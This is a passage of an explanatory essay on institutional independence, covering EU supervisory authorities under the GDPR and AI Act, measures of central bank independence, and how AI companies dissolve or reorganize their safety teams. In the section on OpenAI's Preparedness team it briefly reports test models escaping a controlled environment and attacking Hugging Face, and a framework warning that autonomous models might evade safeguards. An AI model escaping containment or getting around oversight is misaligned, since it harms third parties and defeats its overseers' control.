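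Articles 52 and 53 of the GDPR reflect what the EU learned from its lawsuits. The requirement that an authority have its own staff deals with the Austrian problem, and the requirement of a separate budget goes further than the Court of Justice had demanded in 2012. Article 130 of the treaty forbids central banks and their governors to take instructions from any government or EU institution, and commits governments not to try to influence them. The statute attached to the treaty adds a minimum term of five years for governors and the rules on dismissal that Rimšēvičs used.

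### The authorities for artificial intelligence

The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, requires each country to name at least one market surveillance authority, which enforces the rules against companies, and one notifying authority, which oversees the bodies that certify AI systems. Article 70 requires these authorities to act "independently, impartially and without bias" (European Commission, *Article 70*). It omits the word "complete," which the Court of Justice relied on in 2010 when it interpreted independence to include independence from the government. The article also sets no minimum term for an authority's head.

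Authorities that supervise some uses of AI receive stronger protection. According to the Bundesnetzagentur, the market surveillance authority must be "fully independent" where it deals with biometrics, law enforcement, migration, asylum, border control and justice, fields in which the government itself is likely to be using the system. This suggests that a ministry's agency may supervise other uses, as such agencies already do for toys and machinery. A court might still read "independently" as forbidding a minister to order an investigation dropped, but it would have more difficulty finding a rule against replacing the agency's head.

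Many governments have been slow to name any authority, although the deadline was 2 August 2025. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) reported that by March 2026 the Commission's list of national contact points covered only eight countries. In a fuller count on 17 June 2026, artificialintelligenceact.eu found that nine countries had clearly designated their authorities, twelve had partly done so, and the position in six was unclear. Austria had opened an AI service desk but appointed neither authority. In January, France still had only a draft plan, which spread the work among existing agencies coordinated by its economy ministry. However, all 27 countries had named the bodies that protect fundamental rights under the Act.

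A government that delays setting up a supervisory authority gives up no power, and the Court of Justice has no official to protect. The Commission can sue the government for the delay, but the data protection cases suggest that this could take years.

The choice of authority has also caused disputes. The European Commission's list *Market surveillance authorities under AI Act* names Italy's national cybersecurity agency as the country's contact point. That agency comes under the prime minister's office, whereas Italy's data protection authority had argued in 2024 that the work should go to an independent body such as itself. In Germany, the government's implementing bill gave most of the work to the Bundesnetzagentur and set up an independent chamber inside it for the sensitive fields. The German data protection authorities had argued that the AI Act assigned those fields to them. Giving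 the work to data protection authorities would have brought the GDPR's protections with it. That may be one reason governments chose other bodies, although expertise in product safety and industry is also a legitimate reason.

The EU treated its own institutions more strictly. The European Data Protection Supervisor enforces the AI Act against them, and only the Court of Justice can dismiss the Supervisor.

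EU law can stop a national government from reorganizing an authority to remove its head, but it does much less to stop EU legislators from giving the authority's work to another body. The European Parliament and the Council of the European Union amended the AI Act through the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law meant to simplify the act's application. The amendment kept the wording of the independence requirement in Article 70. But the Commission's original proposal, from November 2025, would also have moved the supervision of many systems built on general-purpose AI models from national authorities to the AI Office, a department of the Commission.

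## Measuring independence in law and in practice

Researchers need numerical measures of independence to test whether legal protection makes a difference across dozens of countries. Most of this work concerns central banks, because almost every country has one and inflation gives a rough measure of results. Some researchers score the text of the law, while others track what happens to the people who run the bank, and the two methods often give different results.

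### Scoring the law

*Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti, 1992) introduced the index that most later work builds on. It scores the central bank laws of 72 countries from the 1950s to the 1980s on 16 items, each from 0 (no independence) to 1. Four items cover the length of the governor's term, who appoints the governor, the grounds for dismissal, and whether the governor may hold another government post. Three cover who makes policy, who wins a disagreement with the government, and whether the bank has a part in the budget process. One measures how much priority the law gives to stable prices. The remaining eight cover limits on lending to the government, because a government that can borrow freely from its central bank can pay its bills with new money.

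Suppose a president appoints a central bank governor (0) for seven years (0.75) and can dismiss her only for reasons unrelated to policy (0.83), and the law bars her from other government posts (1). These four scores average 0.65. With assumed scores for the rest of the law, the bank's total is 0.51.

| Group of items | Weight | Score | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governor | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.13 |
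| Policy decisions | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Objectives | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.06 |
| Limits on lending | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.27 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.51 |

If a new law let the president dismiss the governor at will, her dismissal score would drop to 0, but the total would fall only from 0.51 to 0.47, because the dismissal rule makes up 5% of the index. In the 1980s West Germany scored 0.69, the United States 0.48 and Japan 0.18, so a change of 0.04 would hardly affect a country's rank. Cukierman and colleagues chose the weights by judgment, with inflation in mind, and equal weights gave them similar results. But the dismissal rule should surely count for more than 5% in a measure of how easily a government can take a decision back.

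A law that doesn't mention dismissal scores 1, higher than one with for-cause protection. That makes little sense in the United States, where the president can usually remove an officer if the statute doesn't address removal. A score based on the text can also miss a court's change to the law. The Federal Trade Commission's statute still lists three permitted causes for removal, although the Supreme Court made them unenforceable in June 2026.

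The index also leaves out how hard it is to change the law. A clause gets the same score in an ordinary statute, which a parliament can amend by simple majority, as in a treaty that can be changed only with the consent of 27 governments. The extended index in Romelli (2024), *Notes on the Central Bank Independence*, covers 155 countries and adds the bank's finances and its duty to publish information. According to the QoG Institute's *Data on Central Bank Independence*, the accompanying dataset also records whether the constitution entrenches the bank's independence. This is a step towards measuring how hard independence is to reverse, but a yes-or-no answer doesn't distinguish constitutions that are easy to amend from ones that are nearly impossible to change.

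*Revisiting Central Bank Independence in the World* (Garriga, 2025) is the largest update of the original index and covers 192 countries from 1970 to 2023. Garriga identified 426 reforms that affected independence, of which 345 raised the overall score and 74 lowered it. Reversals have become relatively more common, with 42 of the 174 reforms after 2000 lowering the score. Romelli's data show a somewhat smaller share of reversals in recent years. A survey by Sylvester Eijffinger and Jakob de Haan, announced by IMFS (2026), a research institute in Frankfurt, cites 35 increases and only seven declines after 2016. The counts cover different periods and countries, and Garriga's additional countries tend to have less independent central banks.

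In the 1990s governments strengthened all four groups of protections. Since 2000 they have mostly strengthened the three that do not cover governors. The average protection of governors has not risen, and in Latin America and the Caribbean it has fallen. Governments have been more willing to limit their own borrowing than to give up control over who runs the bank.

### Counting departures

From 1950 to 1989, governors of Argentina's central bank had four-year legal terms but served about 13 months on average. By tradition, they offered to resign whenever there was a new government or finance minister. Argentina still scored 0.40 for legal independence in the 1980s, above the median.

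Cukierman and colleagues therefore also used the *turnover rate*, the average number of changes of governor per year. Five changes in twenty years give a rate of 0.25, or an average tenure of four years. Most countries hold elections at least four years apart, so a governor at a bank with a higher rate typically serves for less time than the government. Such a governor has little reason to begin a policy whose benefits will come after the next election, and the government has frequent chances to choose someone more compliant. Cukierman and colleagues put the threshold at which turnover threatens independence somewhere between 0.2 and 0.25.

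No industrial country in the sample had an average governor turnover rate above 0.2, whereas more than half of the developing countries did. Governors' legal terms of office explained very little of the variation in turnover, and turnover was almost uncorrelated with legal independence.

A low turnover rate is much harder to interpret. Iceland changed its central bank governor once in 29 years, the lowest rate in the sample, yet it had the highest inflation of any industrial country. A governor who always gives the government what it wants may keep the job for decades. Cukierman and colleagues thought this was probably true of Iceland, Denmark, Norway and the United Kingdom.

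The timing of departures helps to separate political replacements from routine ones. *Political Influence on the Central Bank* (Cukierman and Webb, 1995) measures *political vulnerability* as the share of changes of government that are followed by a new central bank governor within six months. If this happened after six of a country's ten changes of government, its score is 0.6. With an average turnover of 0.25 governors a year, chance alone would produce a score of only about 0.125.

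A recent case in Bangladesh would count towards such a score. Prothom Alo's *BB Governor change* (2026) reports that the central bank's governor met the new government's finance minister in February 2026 and expected to stay in office, but learned the next afternoon that he had lost the job.

Political vulnerability is a better guide than turnover to the danger that political insurance is meant to prevent. But researchers can calculate it only where governments change, so it would have been of little use in Japan during the Liberal Democrats' four decades in power. It also doesn't capture cases in which a governor keeps the job by quickly adapting to the new government.

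### Inflation and the direction of cause

Cukierman and colleagues compared these measures with inflation, using one observation per country per decade. They measured inflation as the share of its value that money lost in a year, so that a few cases of hyperinflation would not dominate the results. On this measure, inflation of 100% counts as a loss of one half.

In industrial countries, more legal independence went with lower inflation. A rise in the legal score from Belgium's 0.17 to West Germany's 0.69 corresponds to a fall of about three percentage points in money's annual loss of value. The limits on lending accounted for this result, and the rules on the governor's appointment and dismissal added nothing significant. In developing countries, the legal score made no measurable difference, but inflation was strongly related to the turnover of governors. An increase in the turnover rate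 from 0.2 to 0.45 went with an extra seven percentage points in money's annual loss of value, roughly the difference between 11% and 20% inflation.

Garriga and César Rodriguez reported in 2020 that legal independence went with lower inflation in developing countries, so the earlier finding that law doesn't matter there now looks too strong. Garriga's larger dataset shows the same association worldwide, though she presents it as a check on the data, not as proof of cause. The choice of countries can also affect the results. More independence went with lower unemployment in her full sample, but the link disappeared when she used only the countries and years in either of two earlier datasets.

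Other differences between countries could produce these associations. Econofact's *The Erosion of Central Bank Independence* (2025) points out that countries with more effective governments tend to have lower inflation, and such governments may also be more likely to respect a central bank's independence. The Congressional Research Service's *Central Bank Independence and Economic Performance* reports the objection that countries that already want stability may be more likely to create independent central banks. Keefer and Stasavage find that legal independence works better where several political actors must agree to change policy, so its effect may also differ between countries.

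Reverse causation is a more serious problem with turnover, since high inflation can lead to a governor's removal. Cukierman and colleagues found that high turnover in one decade predicted inflation in the next and that high inflation also predicted turnover, which they described as a vicious circle. When they used the previous decade's figures to isolate the effect of turnover on inflation, the effect remained strong. However, a country with weak institutions may have had high turnover and high inflation in both decades, so this method does not fully separate cause from effect.

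Dreher, Sturm and de Haan (2008), in *Does high inflation cause central bankers to lose their job?*, tested the reverse effect directly with data on governors in 137 countries from 1970 to 2004. A governor was more likely to lose the job in a given year if inflation was high, if an election took place, if the political system was unstable, or if more of the term had passed. Once they allowed for the effect of inflation on dismissals, turnover no longer helped explain differences in inflation between countries, and they concluded that turnover is a poor indicator of independence. High turnover is still a sign that something is wrong at a central bank, but it doesn't show that political interference came first.

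### Which departures matter

The turnover rate is flawed partly because it counts retirements and purges alike. Vuletin and Zhu (2011), in *Replacing a “Disobedient” Central Bank Governor with a “Docile” One*, separated governors who left early from those who finished their terms, and checked whether each successor came from the executive branch. They found that only early exits and replacements by government allies raised inflation.

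*The Macroeconomic Consequences of Undermining Central Bank Independence* (Bolhuis, Mano and Thorell, 2026) uses news coverage to classify 132 changes of governor at 28 central banks between 2000 and 2024. It counts a change as political if the government pushed the old governor out or chose the new one for political reasons. By this standard, 38% of the changes were political. The share was 48% in emerging markets and 13% in advanced economies. The paper counts Raghuram Rajan's departure from the Reserve Bank of India in 2016 as political. He completed his three-year term, but he had faced public attacks, and his predecessors over the previous two decades had all received extensions.

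Governors who left in political changes had served 3.4 years on average, compared with 6.1 for the others. Part of this gap comes from the definition, since an early removal is much more likely to count as political. The share of political changes in a country had almost no relationship to its legal independence score.

After a political change of governor, short-term interest rates fell, inflation rose and the economy grew faster for a while. This resembles the boom that surprise inflation produces in the standard monetary model before people adjust. Forecasters also expected political appointees to respond less to inflation. For each additional percentage point of inflation they expected, they expected an ordinary governor to set interest rates about 0.73 points higher, but a political appointee only about 0.5.

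Long-term inflation expectations rose only when the new governor also had unorthodox views, such as a willingness to help finance the government. In those cases, expectations rose by about one percentage point over two years relative to similar countries. So forecasters seem to distinguish between a governor chosen for political reasons and one who will abandon price stability.

Bolhuis and colleagues provide better evidence than a raw turnover rate because they allowed for economic trends before each change. But they had only 50 political changes to study, many of them in a few countries. Journalists may also be more likely to report political motives where the economy is already in trouble, which would affect which changes were classified as political.

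### Choosing the governor instead of dismissing one

A government can also wait for a term to end and appoint an ally. Ioannidou and colleagues rated the independence of 317 appointments in 57 countries between 1985 and 2020 and found that appointments became more political after protective reforms. The effect was strongest in countries that both protected the governor from interference and gave the central bank control of monetary policy.

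Here appointments replaced direct control, a clear example of the "seesaw" Acemoglu and colleagues described. The tendency was weaker in countries joining the European Union or receiving support from the International Monetary Fund, which fits Elster's point about outside enforcers.

A governor one standard deviation more independent at appointment was also associated with inflation 0.46 percentage points lower and a probability of a sovereign debt crisis 4.1 points lower. Ioannidou and colleagues warn that causation may run the other way, because governments under financial pressure may be more likely to appoint allies. They therefore examined government bond prices in the days around each appointment announcement. A more independent appointee raised returns by about 0.12% over 11 days. This effect is small, but a country's long-standing problems are less likely to explain it because investors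 already knew about them.

### When the threat is enough

Richard Nixon pressed Arthur Burns, the chair of the Federal Reserve, hard to keep interest rates low. Burns stayed in office for eight years, so a measure based on early dismissals would give the Fed the highest possible score for that period. The same problem affects every measure that relies on departures, because governors who foresee a dismissal can avoid it by obeying.

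Ioannidou and colleagues also mention less direct methods. From 2018, President Trump repeatedly threatened to fire Fed chair Jerome Powell. In Greece, prosecutors brought a case against the central bank governor's wife, which many people saw as a way to make him resign. A court eventually acquitted her. A turnover rate would capture such pressure only if the governor left.

Some researchers measure political pressure on central banks directly. Thomas Havrilesky searched the Wall Street Journal for signals from the government to the Fed between 1964 and 1991, and scored each as a call for lower or higher interest rates. Each additional signal was associated with a change of about 0.05 percentage points in the Fed's interest rate. Carola Binder (2021) collected reports of political pressure on 118 central banks, and found that pressure for lower rates was associated with higher inflation afterwards.

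Thomas Drechsel used archives to study private contacts between presidents and Fed officials, 92% of which were with the chair. A meeting with the president may not involve pressure, so he used what historians know about Nixon and Burns to identify when it did. He found that political pressure raised prices persistently.

Baretti, Collodel and Zacché (2026), in *Jawboning the Fed*, measured public pressure on the Fed from 1988 to 2025. They used three language models to classify 11,696 Reuters articles, kept a classification only if at least two models agreed, and identified 923 events in which a politician commented on the Fed. They then compared the dates when officials in power called for lower rates with movements in financial markets.

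Each such event lowered investors' expectations of interest rates over the next three months by about 0.01 percentage points, equivalent to a four-percentage-point rise in the probability of a quarter-point cut at the Fed's next meeting. Calls for higher rates had no detectable effect. Expected inflation did not change, which suggests that investors thought the Fed might make small concessions but would still control inflation.

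Politicians may call for lower rates when the economy needs them, in which case investors would be reacting to the economy. Baretti and colleagues have good evidence against this, because the response was larger when the president's side was better represented on the Fed's Board of Governors. The board's makeup would not matter if the statements only reflected economic conditions. Their result also helps explain why a president would want to replace Lisa Cook, since pressure appears to work better on a friendlier board.

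Even these measures can't detect complete obedience, because a government has no reason to pressure a governor who already does what it wants. The best way to detect it is to look at what happened when the bank and the government disagreed.

Cukierman and colleagues surveyed monetary policy specialists in 23 countries, asking among other things whether the central bank had ever clearly won a conflict with the government. The overall questionnaire score was strongly related to inflation, even after they allowed for the turnover of governors and the bank's legal independence. But specialists may have rated a bank as more independent because they knew its inflation record, so part of that relationship could be circular.

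### Regulators and company safety bodies

Fabrizio Gilardi adapted the legal index to regulators of industries such as telecommunications and energy. In *The Formal Independence of Regulators* (2005), he compared regulators in 17 countries and seven sectors. They tended to have more legal independence where governments most needed to reassure investors, as in newly opened utility markets, and where a government was more likely to lose office. These results support both the commitment and political insurance explanations for delegation.

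It is less certain that legal independence makes regulators independent in practice. Martino Maggetti's *De Facto Independence after Delegation* (2007) studied 16 European agencies and concluded that legal independence was neither necessary nor sufficient for independence in practice. The agency's age and its membership of European networks of regulators also mattered. However, Chris Hanretty and Christel Koop's *Shall the Law Set Them Free?* (2013) used the replacement of agency heads to measure independence in practice and found that stronger legal protection increased it.

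Laurenz Ennser-Jedenastik's *The Politicization of Regulatory Agencies* (2016) suggests how both could be right. Among about 700 senior appointees at more than 100 agencies in Western Europe, people with ties to a governing party were more likely to get the job at agencies with more legal independence. Legal independence may protect the head of an agency from dismissal while making governments more careful to appoint an ally. Ioannidou and colleagues found the same pattern at central banks.

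One could easily score a company's safety committee the same way, by asking who appoints its members, who can dismiss them and on what grounds, who sets its budget, and who wins if it disagrees with the chief executive. A useful score would give these questions much more weight than the central bank index does. It would also have to record whether the answers are in the charter or only in an internal policy.

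Counting departures would be less useful, because most of these bodies are young and have few members. Suppose a committee's head has a 25% chance of losing the job each year, a rate that would suggest dependence at a central bank. The head would still have a 42% chance of keeping it for the first three years. An analyst could learn more by checking how often members left within six months of a new chief executive's arrival or of a decision the company disliked. If a committee has delayed a product its company badly wanted to release, and the members still have their seats and budget a year later, that is better evidence of independence than several years without a dispute.

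## How AI companies dissolve and rebuild their own safety bodies

AI companies have set up many of their safety and ethics teams, panels and councils by management decision alone. An executive can end one without a vote, a stated cause or notice. No statute or charter clause protects these bodies, so almost the only deterrent to dissolving them is how employees, customers and the press might react.

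### What these bodies have and lack

An internal safety team usually has researchers, some computing power and early access to the company's models. It reviews products and recommends changes. An outside council often only receives briefings and gives advice. Neither normally has fixed terms of office, a budget that management can't cut, or the power to stop a release. American companies can dismiss most employees at will. Gwynne Wilcox could ask a judge to reinstate her when President Trump removed her from the National Labor Relations Board, but members of a disbanded safety team have no such claim because no law required the team to exist.

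Even a senior internal body may have only advisory power. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes how the company tests its models for capabilities that could cause severe harm, such as helping people make biological weapons. A Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI's own leaders, recommends safeguards. The company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees those decisions. For the most dangerous capabilities, OpenAI commits to halting further development until it has specified adequate safeguards, but the advisory group can only recommend a halt.

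### Seven bodies that management ended

| Body | Ended | Its job | Reason the company gave | Where the work or staff went |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind Health's independent reviewers | November 2018 | Scrutinize the health team and publish reports | A British panel did not suit a global team | The health team joined Google; the panel had no successor |
| Google's external ethics council | April 2019 | Advise on difficult questions about AI | It could not work as Google had wanted | Google promised to seek outside opinions in other ways |
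| Microsoft's Ethics and Society team | March 2023 | Help product teams spot and prevent harms | Part of wider layoffs | The Office of Responsible AI and staff in product groups |
| Meta's Responsible AI team | November 2023 | Find problems such as bias in Meta's AI systems | To bring staff closer to products | Mostly the generative AI group |
| OpenAI's Superalignment team | May 2024 | Find ways to control AI much more capable than people | To integrate the work into research | Other research teams |
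| OpenAI's AGI Readiness team | October 2024 | Advise on whether OpenAI and the world were ready for human-level AI | No detailed reason; its head announced the change as he left | Other teams |
| OpenAI's Mission Alignment team | February 2026 | Keep AI systems safe, trustworthy and aligned with human values | Routine reorganization | Other roles in the company |

In 2016, DeepMind created a panel of unpaid reviewers to review its health team's work with British hospitals, which involved patients' records. The panel could publish criticism and hire outside experts. In June 2018 it urged DeepMind Health to entrench its separation from Alphabet, Google's parent company, so that its promises would last. Five months later, DeepMind announced that the team would move to Google, which the panel had no power to prevent.

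Microsoft dismantled its team in stages. The team had about 30 members in 2020, and a reorganization in October 2022 cut it to about seven. According to the newsletter Platformer, a vice president told the staff that top executives were pressing hard to get OpenAI's newest models to customers. One employee asked him to reconsider, and he declined. Microsoft eliminated the rest of the team five months later. Platformer reported the cuts only then, although the first had been much larger. This fits Jensen's model of delegation, in which a principal who moves in small steps faces very little penalty for each one.

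OpenAI launched the Superalignment team in July 2023 and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, to use over four years. The team never received it, according to press reports. The promise was also ambiguous about the amount. If OpenAI's total capacity doubled every year, a fifth of the 2023 capacity in each of the four years would have fallen from 20% of the total in the first year to 2.5% in the fourth. A fifth of one year's capacity spread over the four years would have fallen from 5% to about 0.6%.

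The two leaders of OpenAI's Superalignment team, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024. Leike publicly criticized the company's priorities (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety*). According to Fortune (2024), OpenAI moved the remaining members into its wider research and announced a new safety committee later that month.

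OpenAI's AGI Readiness team ended in October 2024. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, or AI that can match people at most kinds of work. The team's head, Miles Brundage, said other teams would take on its staff and OpenAI's chief economist would take over its economic research (Fortune, 2024).

By then OpenAI had formed the Mission Alignment team, which Gizmodo described as apparently the successor to Superalignment. The team lasted less than a year and a half. Ropek (2026), in *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*, reported that its members had moved to other roles and that its leader, Joshua Achiam, had become the company's "chief futurist." Achiam resigned from OpenAI that July.

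In most of these cases the team's members stayed at the company, often working on similar problems, so a team's work can continue after the team is dissolved. But each replacement team starts without a record of past disagreements, and its members must relearn whose approval they need and which test results they can see.

### What changed in OpenAI's Preparedness team

OpenAI's Preparedness team assesses whether the company's models could cause catastrophes. AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, a database summary of the company's December 2023 plan, lists the team and the Safety Advisory Group among the bodies the plan created. The team's leadership has been unstable since then. Its first head moved to other work in mid-2024, and the second stepped down in 2025. The newsletter Obsolete reported that a company spokesperson then described the leader of the Safety Advisory Group as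 "functionally heading up all of the governance work." OpenAI hired a third head, Dylan Scandinaro, in early 2026.

In July 2026 Johannes Heidecke, who had run the wider safety organization for two years, left OpenAI. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff in a memo that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, the new vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems under Glaese, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026). In *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, Stan (2026) counted this as the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had placed safety under a research leader. Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* mentions a head of Preparedness, so Scandinaro was still in his post at that point.

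On 17 August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July. OpenAI denied it the next day. In *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), Engadget corrected its earlier story, apologized, and said that, as it understood, the only change was Scandinaro's departure as head. According to Constantin's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), the Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

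The Financial Times and OpenAI agree that Scandinaro no longer leads Preparedness and that the work continues, with senior staff leading it separately by subject, including biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI adds that these leaders all report to Jain. The Financial Times described the leaders and their staff as spread across existing teams, whereas OpenAI regards them as the same Preparedness team with several leaders.

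Part of this dispute is about words, since neither a shared boss nor a retained team name shows that people still make joint assessments. It would be more useful to know whether the subject leaders still produce one assessment of each model, share a budget, and can put a joint objection to Jain, but none of the public statements settles this. OpenAI had also run Preparedness without a separate head for part of 2025, so the August arrangement was less of a break than "disbanded" implies.

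The timing drew much of the attention. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that models it was testing had escaped a controlled environment and attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. The company was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and had described recent cuts as streamlining. Calcalist's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* reports that one source told the Financial Times of "a bubbling sense of anxiety." But the timing is weak evidence of motive, because such an incident would also give a company that took safety seriously a reason to reorganize. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the changes would bring research, safety and model development closer together.

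### Whether spreading safety staff out gives them more influence

Chen's argument for integration is practical. His memo said that OpenAI was training models much faster and releasing them more often, which made safety work harder to coordinate. He wanted safety staff to have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. A separate team that first sees a model when it is nearly finished can do little except approve it or recommend an expensive delay. A safety researcher who works beside the people training the model might persuade them months earlier to leave out some dangerous data, at almost no cost.

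*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023) gives this argument some support. Sanna Ali, Angèle Christin and colleagues interviewed technology company employees whose job was to bring ethical concerns into product development. These employees struggled to get attention in companies that prioritized product launches, and found it hard to express their concerns in the metrics the companies used to judge success. They depended on personal relationships with product teams, which daily contact should strengthen.

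The same study found that frequent reorganizations cut these workers off from the relationships and knowledge they relied on. They had little authority and took a considerable personal risk when they raised a problem. In *It's About Power* (2023), David Widder and colleagues found similar limits among software engineers with ethical concerns, some of whom held back because they needed the income or a work visa. Both studies suggest that someone who objects alone is in a weak position. But they rely on what employees reported, and neither compares how many harmful products central and scattered teams prevent.

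Splitting the work by subject could also leave gaps, because someone has to look at how risks combine. OpenAI warns in its own framework that a model with strong hacking skills and the ability to act on its own for long periods might get around the company's safeguards, which could damage the company's ability to track every other risk. Jain oversees all the subject leaders, and the Safety Advisory Group brings together people from across the company, so Constantin went a little too far in writing that no single team had the whole picture after the change. But Jain reports to Glaese, who is responsible for both research and safety, so one vice president may now settle a disagreement between research and safety before the chief executive or the board hears of it.

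Integrating safety staff into product groups probably gives them more influence over ordinary decisions, where few people object to an early fix. It helps less when a finished model is worth billions and the safety staff think it should wait, because each of them then faces a manager who wants to launch. A company can integrate most of its safety staff and still keep a central team. If it has fifty, it could put forty-five in product groups and keep five together to assess whole models and record objections. Microsoft did something like this when it kept its central Office of Responsible AI, so losing the Ethics and Society team mattered less than it would have without a central office.

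A dispute in October 2026 showed how exposed individual researchers are to dismissal. OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety and alignment. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they told three of the company's oversight bodies that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak, and that conduct considered normal a month earlier now seemed to be grounds for firing. OpenAI replied that an investigation had found they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information," according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the three believed the company had punished them for speaking out about safety or for working with outside researchers, which OpenAI denied.

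The public evidence does not show who is right. Even if OpenAI enforced a rule that any company with secrets needs, colleagues who can't tell what the rule forbids may become more cautious. This matters more if no team leader can raise a concern on their behalf. Employees can still act together without a formal team. The letter mentions a petition, Pacing the Frontier, which 394 OpenAI employees signed. That is far more people than most safety teams have, but signing a petition doesn't give employees the right to see test results before a launch.

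### What it cost to end a body

Resignations have probably done the most harm to companies that dissolved safety teams, though they often came too early to protect the team. Sutskever and Leike left before OpenAI dissolved Superalignment, and Brundage announced the end of AGI Readiness along with his own departure. Once a team's leader has gone, the company loses little more by reorganizing the remaining members, who have lost their best-known defender. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) that the company's AGI safety staff had fallen from about 30 to 16 that year. People who leave one at a time put much less pressure on a company than people who threaten to leave together. In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to quit unless the board brought back Sam Altman, and he returned within days. No comparable group threatened to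 quit to save a safety team.

Employee pressure has changed decisions at Google, but not always in favor of keeping a safety body. After Google announced its ethics council in March 2019, more than 2,000 employees demanded the removal of one member, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her statements on transgender people and immigration. Google ended the whole council nine days after announcing it. In December 2020 Timnit Gebru, co-leader of Google's ethical AI team, lost her job after a dispute over a research paper, and nearly 2,700 employees signed a protest. Google changed some procedures but did not bring her back, and it dismissed the team's other leader two months later.

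The two protests were about the same size, so size alone doesn't explain their different results. Google lost almost nothing by dropping a council that had not yet met, but reinstating Gebru would have required its managers to reverse themselves in a dispute over who controlled the company's research.

Press attention has had similar results. Bogdana Rakova and colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners for *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (2021) and found that companies often acted on ethical problems only after outside pressure, such as bad publicity. In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had pressed departing employees to sign agreements not to criticize it or risk losing their shares. OpenAI released them from the agreements within a week, but it did not restore the Superalignment team, whose dissolution was also in the news. In August 2026, the coverage of Preparedness led OpenAI to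 name for the first time the executive to whom the subject leaders report, but OpenAI kept the new arrangement.

None of the seven bodies in the table was restored after the criticism. The risk of reputational damage may still prevent some closures, but companies rarely announce when it does. Managers can also limit the damage by closing a team in stages or by calling the change integration, which may be accurate. A company gets good publicity as soon as it founds a safety body, while the damage from closing it comes later and depends on whether people are still paying attention.

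Published commitments are hardest to abandon when a law backs them. On its website, OpenAI promised computing power to its Superalignment team, but nobody outside the company could enforce the promise. By contrast, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, serves as the document that California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires. The act requires large developers to follow their published frameworks and to publish and justify any material change within 30 days. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation. The act also forbids developers to retaliate against employees responsible for assessing the gravest risks if they report serious dangers to the authorities or to managers who can act on them.

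These rules protect a procedure and the people who report a danger more than they protect a team. OpenAI's framework mentions the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations as part of deciding whether a model's risks are acceptable, so abolishing the group would probably require a public explanation. But the act sets no minimum number of researchers to supply the group with evidence, so OpenAI could still break up its testing teams as long as it carried out the assessments it had described.

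## Boards and trusts with legal power over AI companies

The safety teams described so far existed because managers wanted them to. Some companies have instead given a board or trust powers that come from the company's charter, a special class of stock or a trust agreement. Executives can't cancel these powers on their own, but a large enough group of stockholders often can.

### What a charter can protect

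Amending a Delaware company's charter normally requires a majority of the outstanding stockholder votes. If the amendment would harm the special rights of one class of stock, a majority of that class must also agree. So if a company issues an outside body the only share of a class that elects three of five directors, that body can veto any amendment that would weaken its right to elect them.

A charter can also require more than a simple majority for particular changes. In Delaware, a company can adopt such a clause by simple majority, but if the clause requires, say, 80%, removing it also takes 80%. The assembly in Elster's example entrenched property rights in the same way.

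A merger is the usual way around such clauses. Delaware courts read class rights narrowly, so a veto over charter amendments may not cover a merger with the same result unless the charter mentions mergers. Managers could also sell the valuable assets to another company, leaving the outside body in control of a company that no longer owns them.

A company can give up its status as a *public benefit corporation* more easily. Directors of such a company must balance profit against a public purpose named in the charter and the interests of people the company affects. Until 2020, Delaware required two thirds of the outstanding shares to approve dropping the status. A majority is now enough, unless the charter sets a higher figure.

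The public may get little notice when an AI company drops its benefit corporation status. Elon Musk's company xAI started as a Nevada benefit corporation in 2023 and had dropped that status by May 2024, but the press didn't report the change until August 2025. Musk controlled the company, so the shareholder vote on the change can't have been much of an obstacle.

Even while a company remains a public benefit corporation, only its stockholders can sue the directors for neglecting the public purpose. They need 2% of the shares in a private Delaware company, or the lesser of 2% and $2 million worth in a listed one. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* put Anthropic's expected value at $1.5 trillion before its share offering in November 2026. Two percent of that is $30 billion, so going public made a lawsuit much easier to bring. Winning one is still difficult, because the law protects almost any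 decision that directors make on good information and without a conflict of interest.

Benefit corporation status matters most when someone tries to buy the company. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), gave the example of Twitter, whose directors would have found it hard to refuse Musk's very high offer even if they had thought him the wrong owner. A benefit corporation's directors have more freedom to refuse such an offer. But the law mostly permits directors to serve the public if they already want to, and does little to make them do so.

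### OpenAI's board in November 2023

In 2023 a nonprofit board controlled OpenAI. The company that built and sold its models had outside investors, but they had no vote on who sat on the board. The directors chose their own successors and could dismiss the chief executive by majority vote. These rules made the board's formal position about as secure as a delegate's can be.

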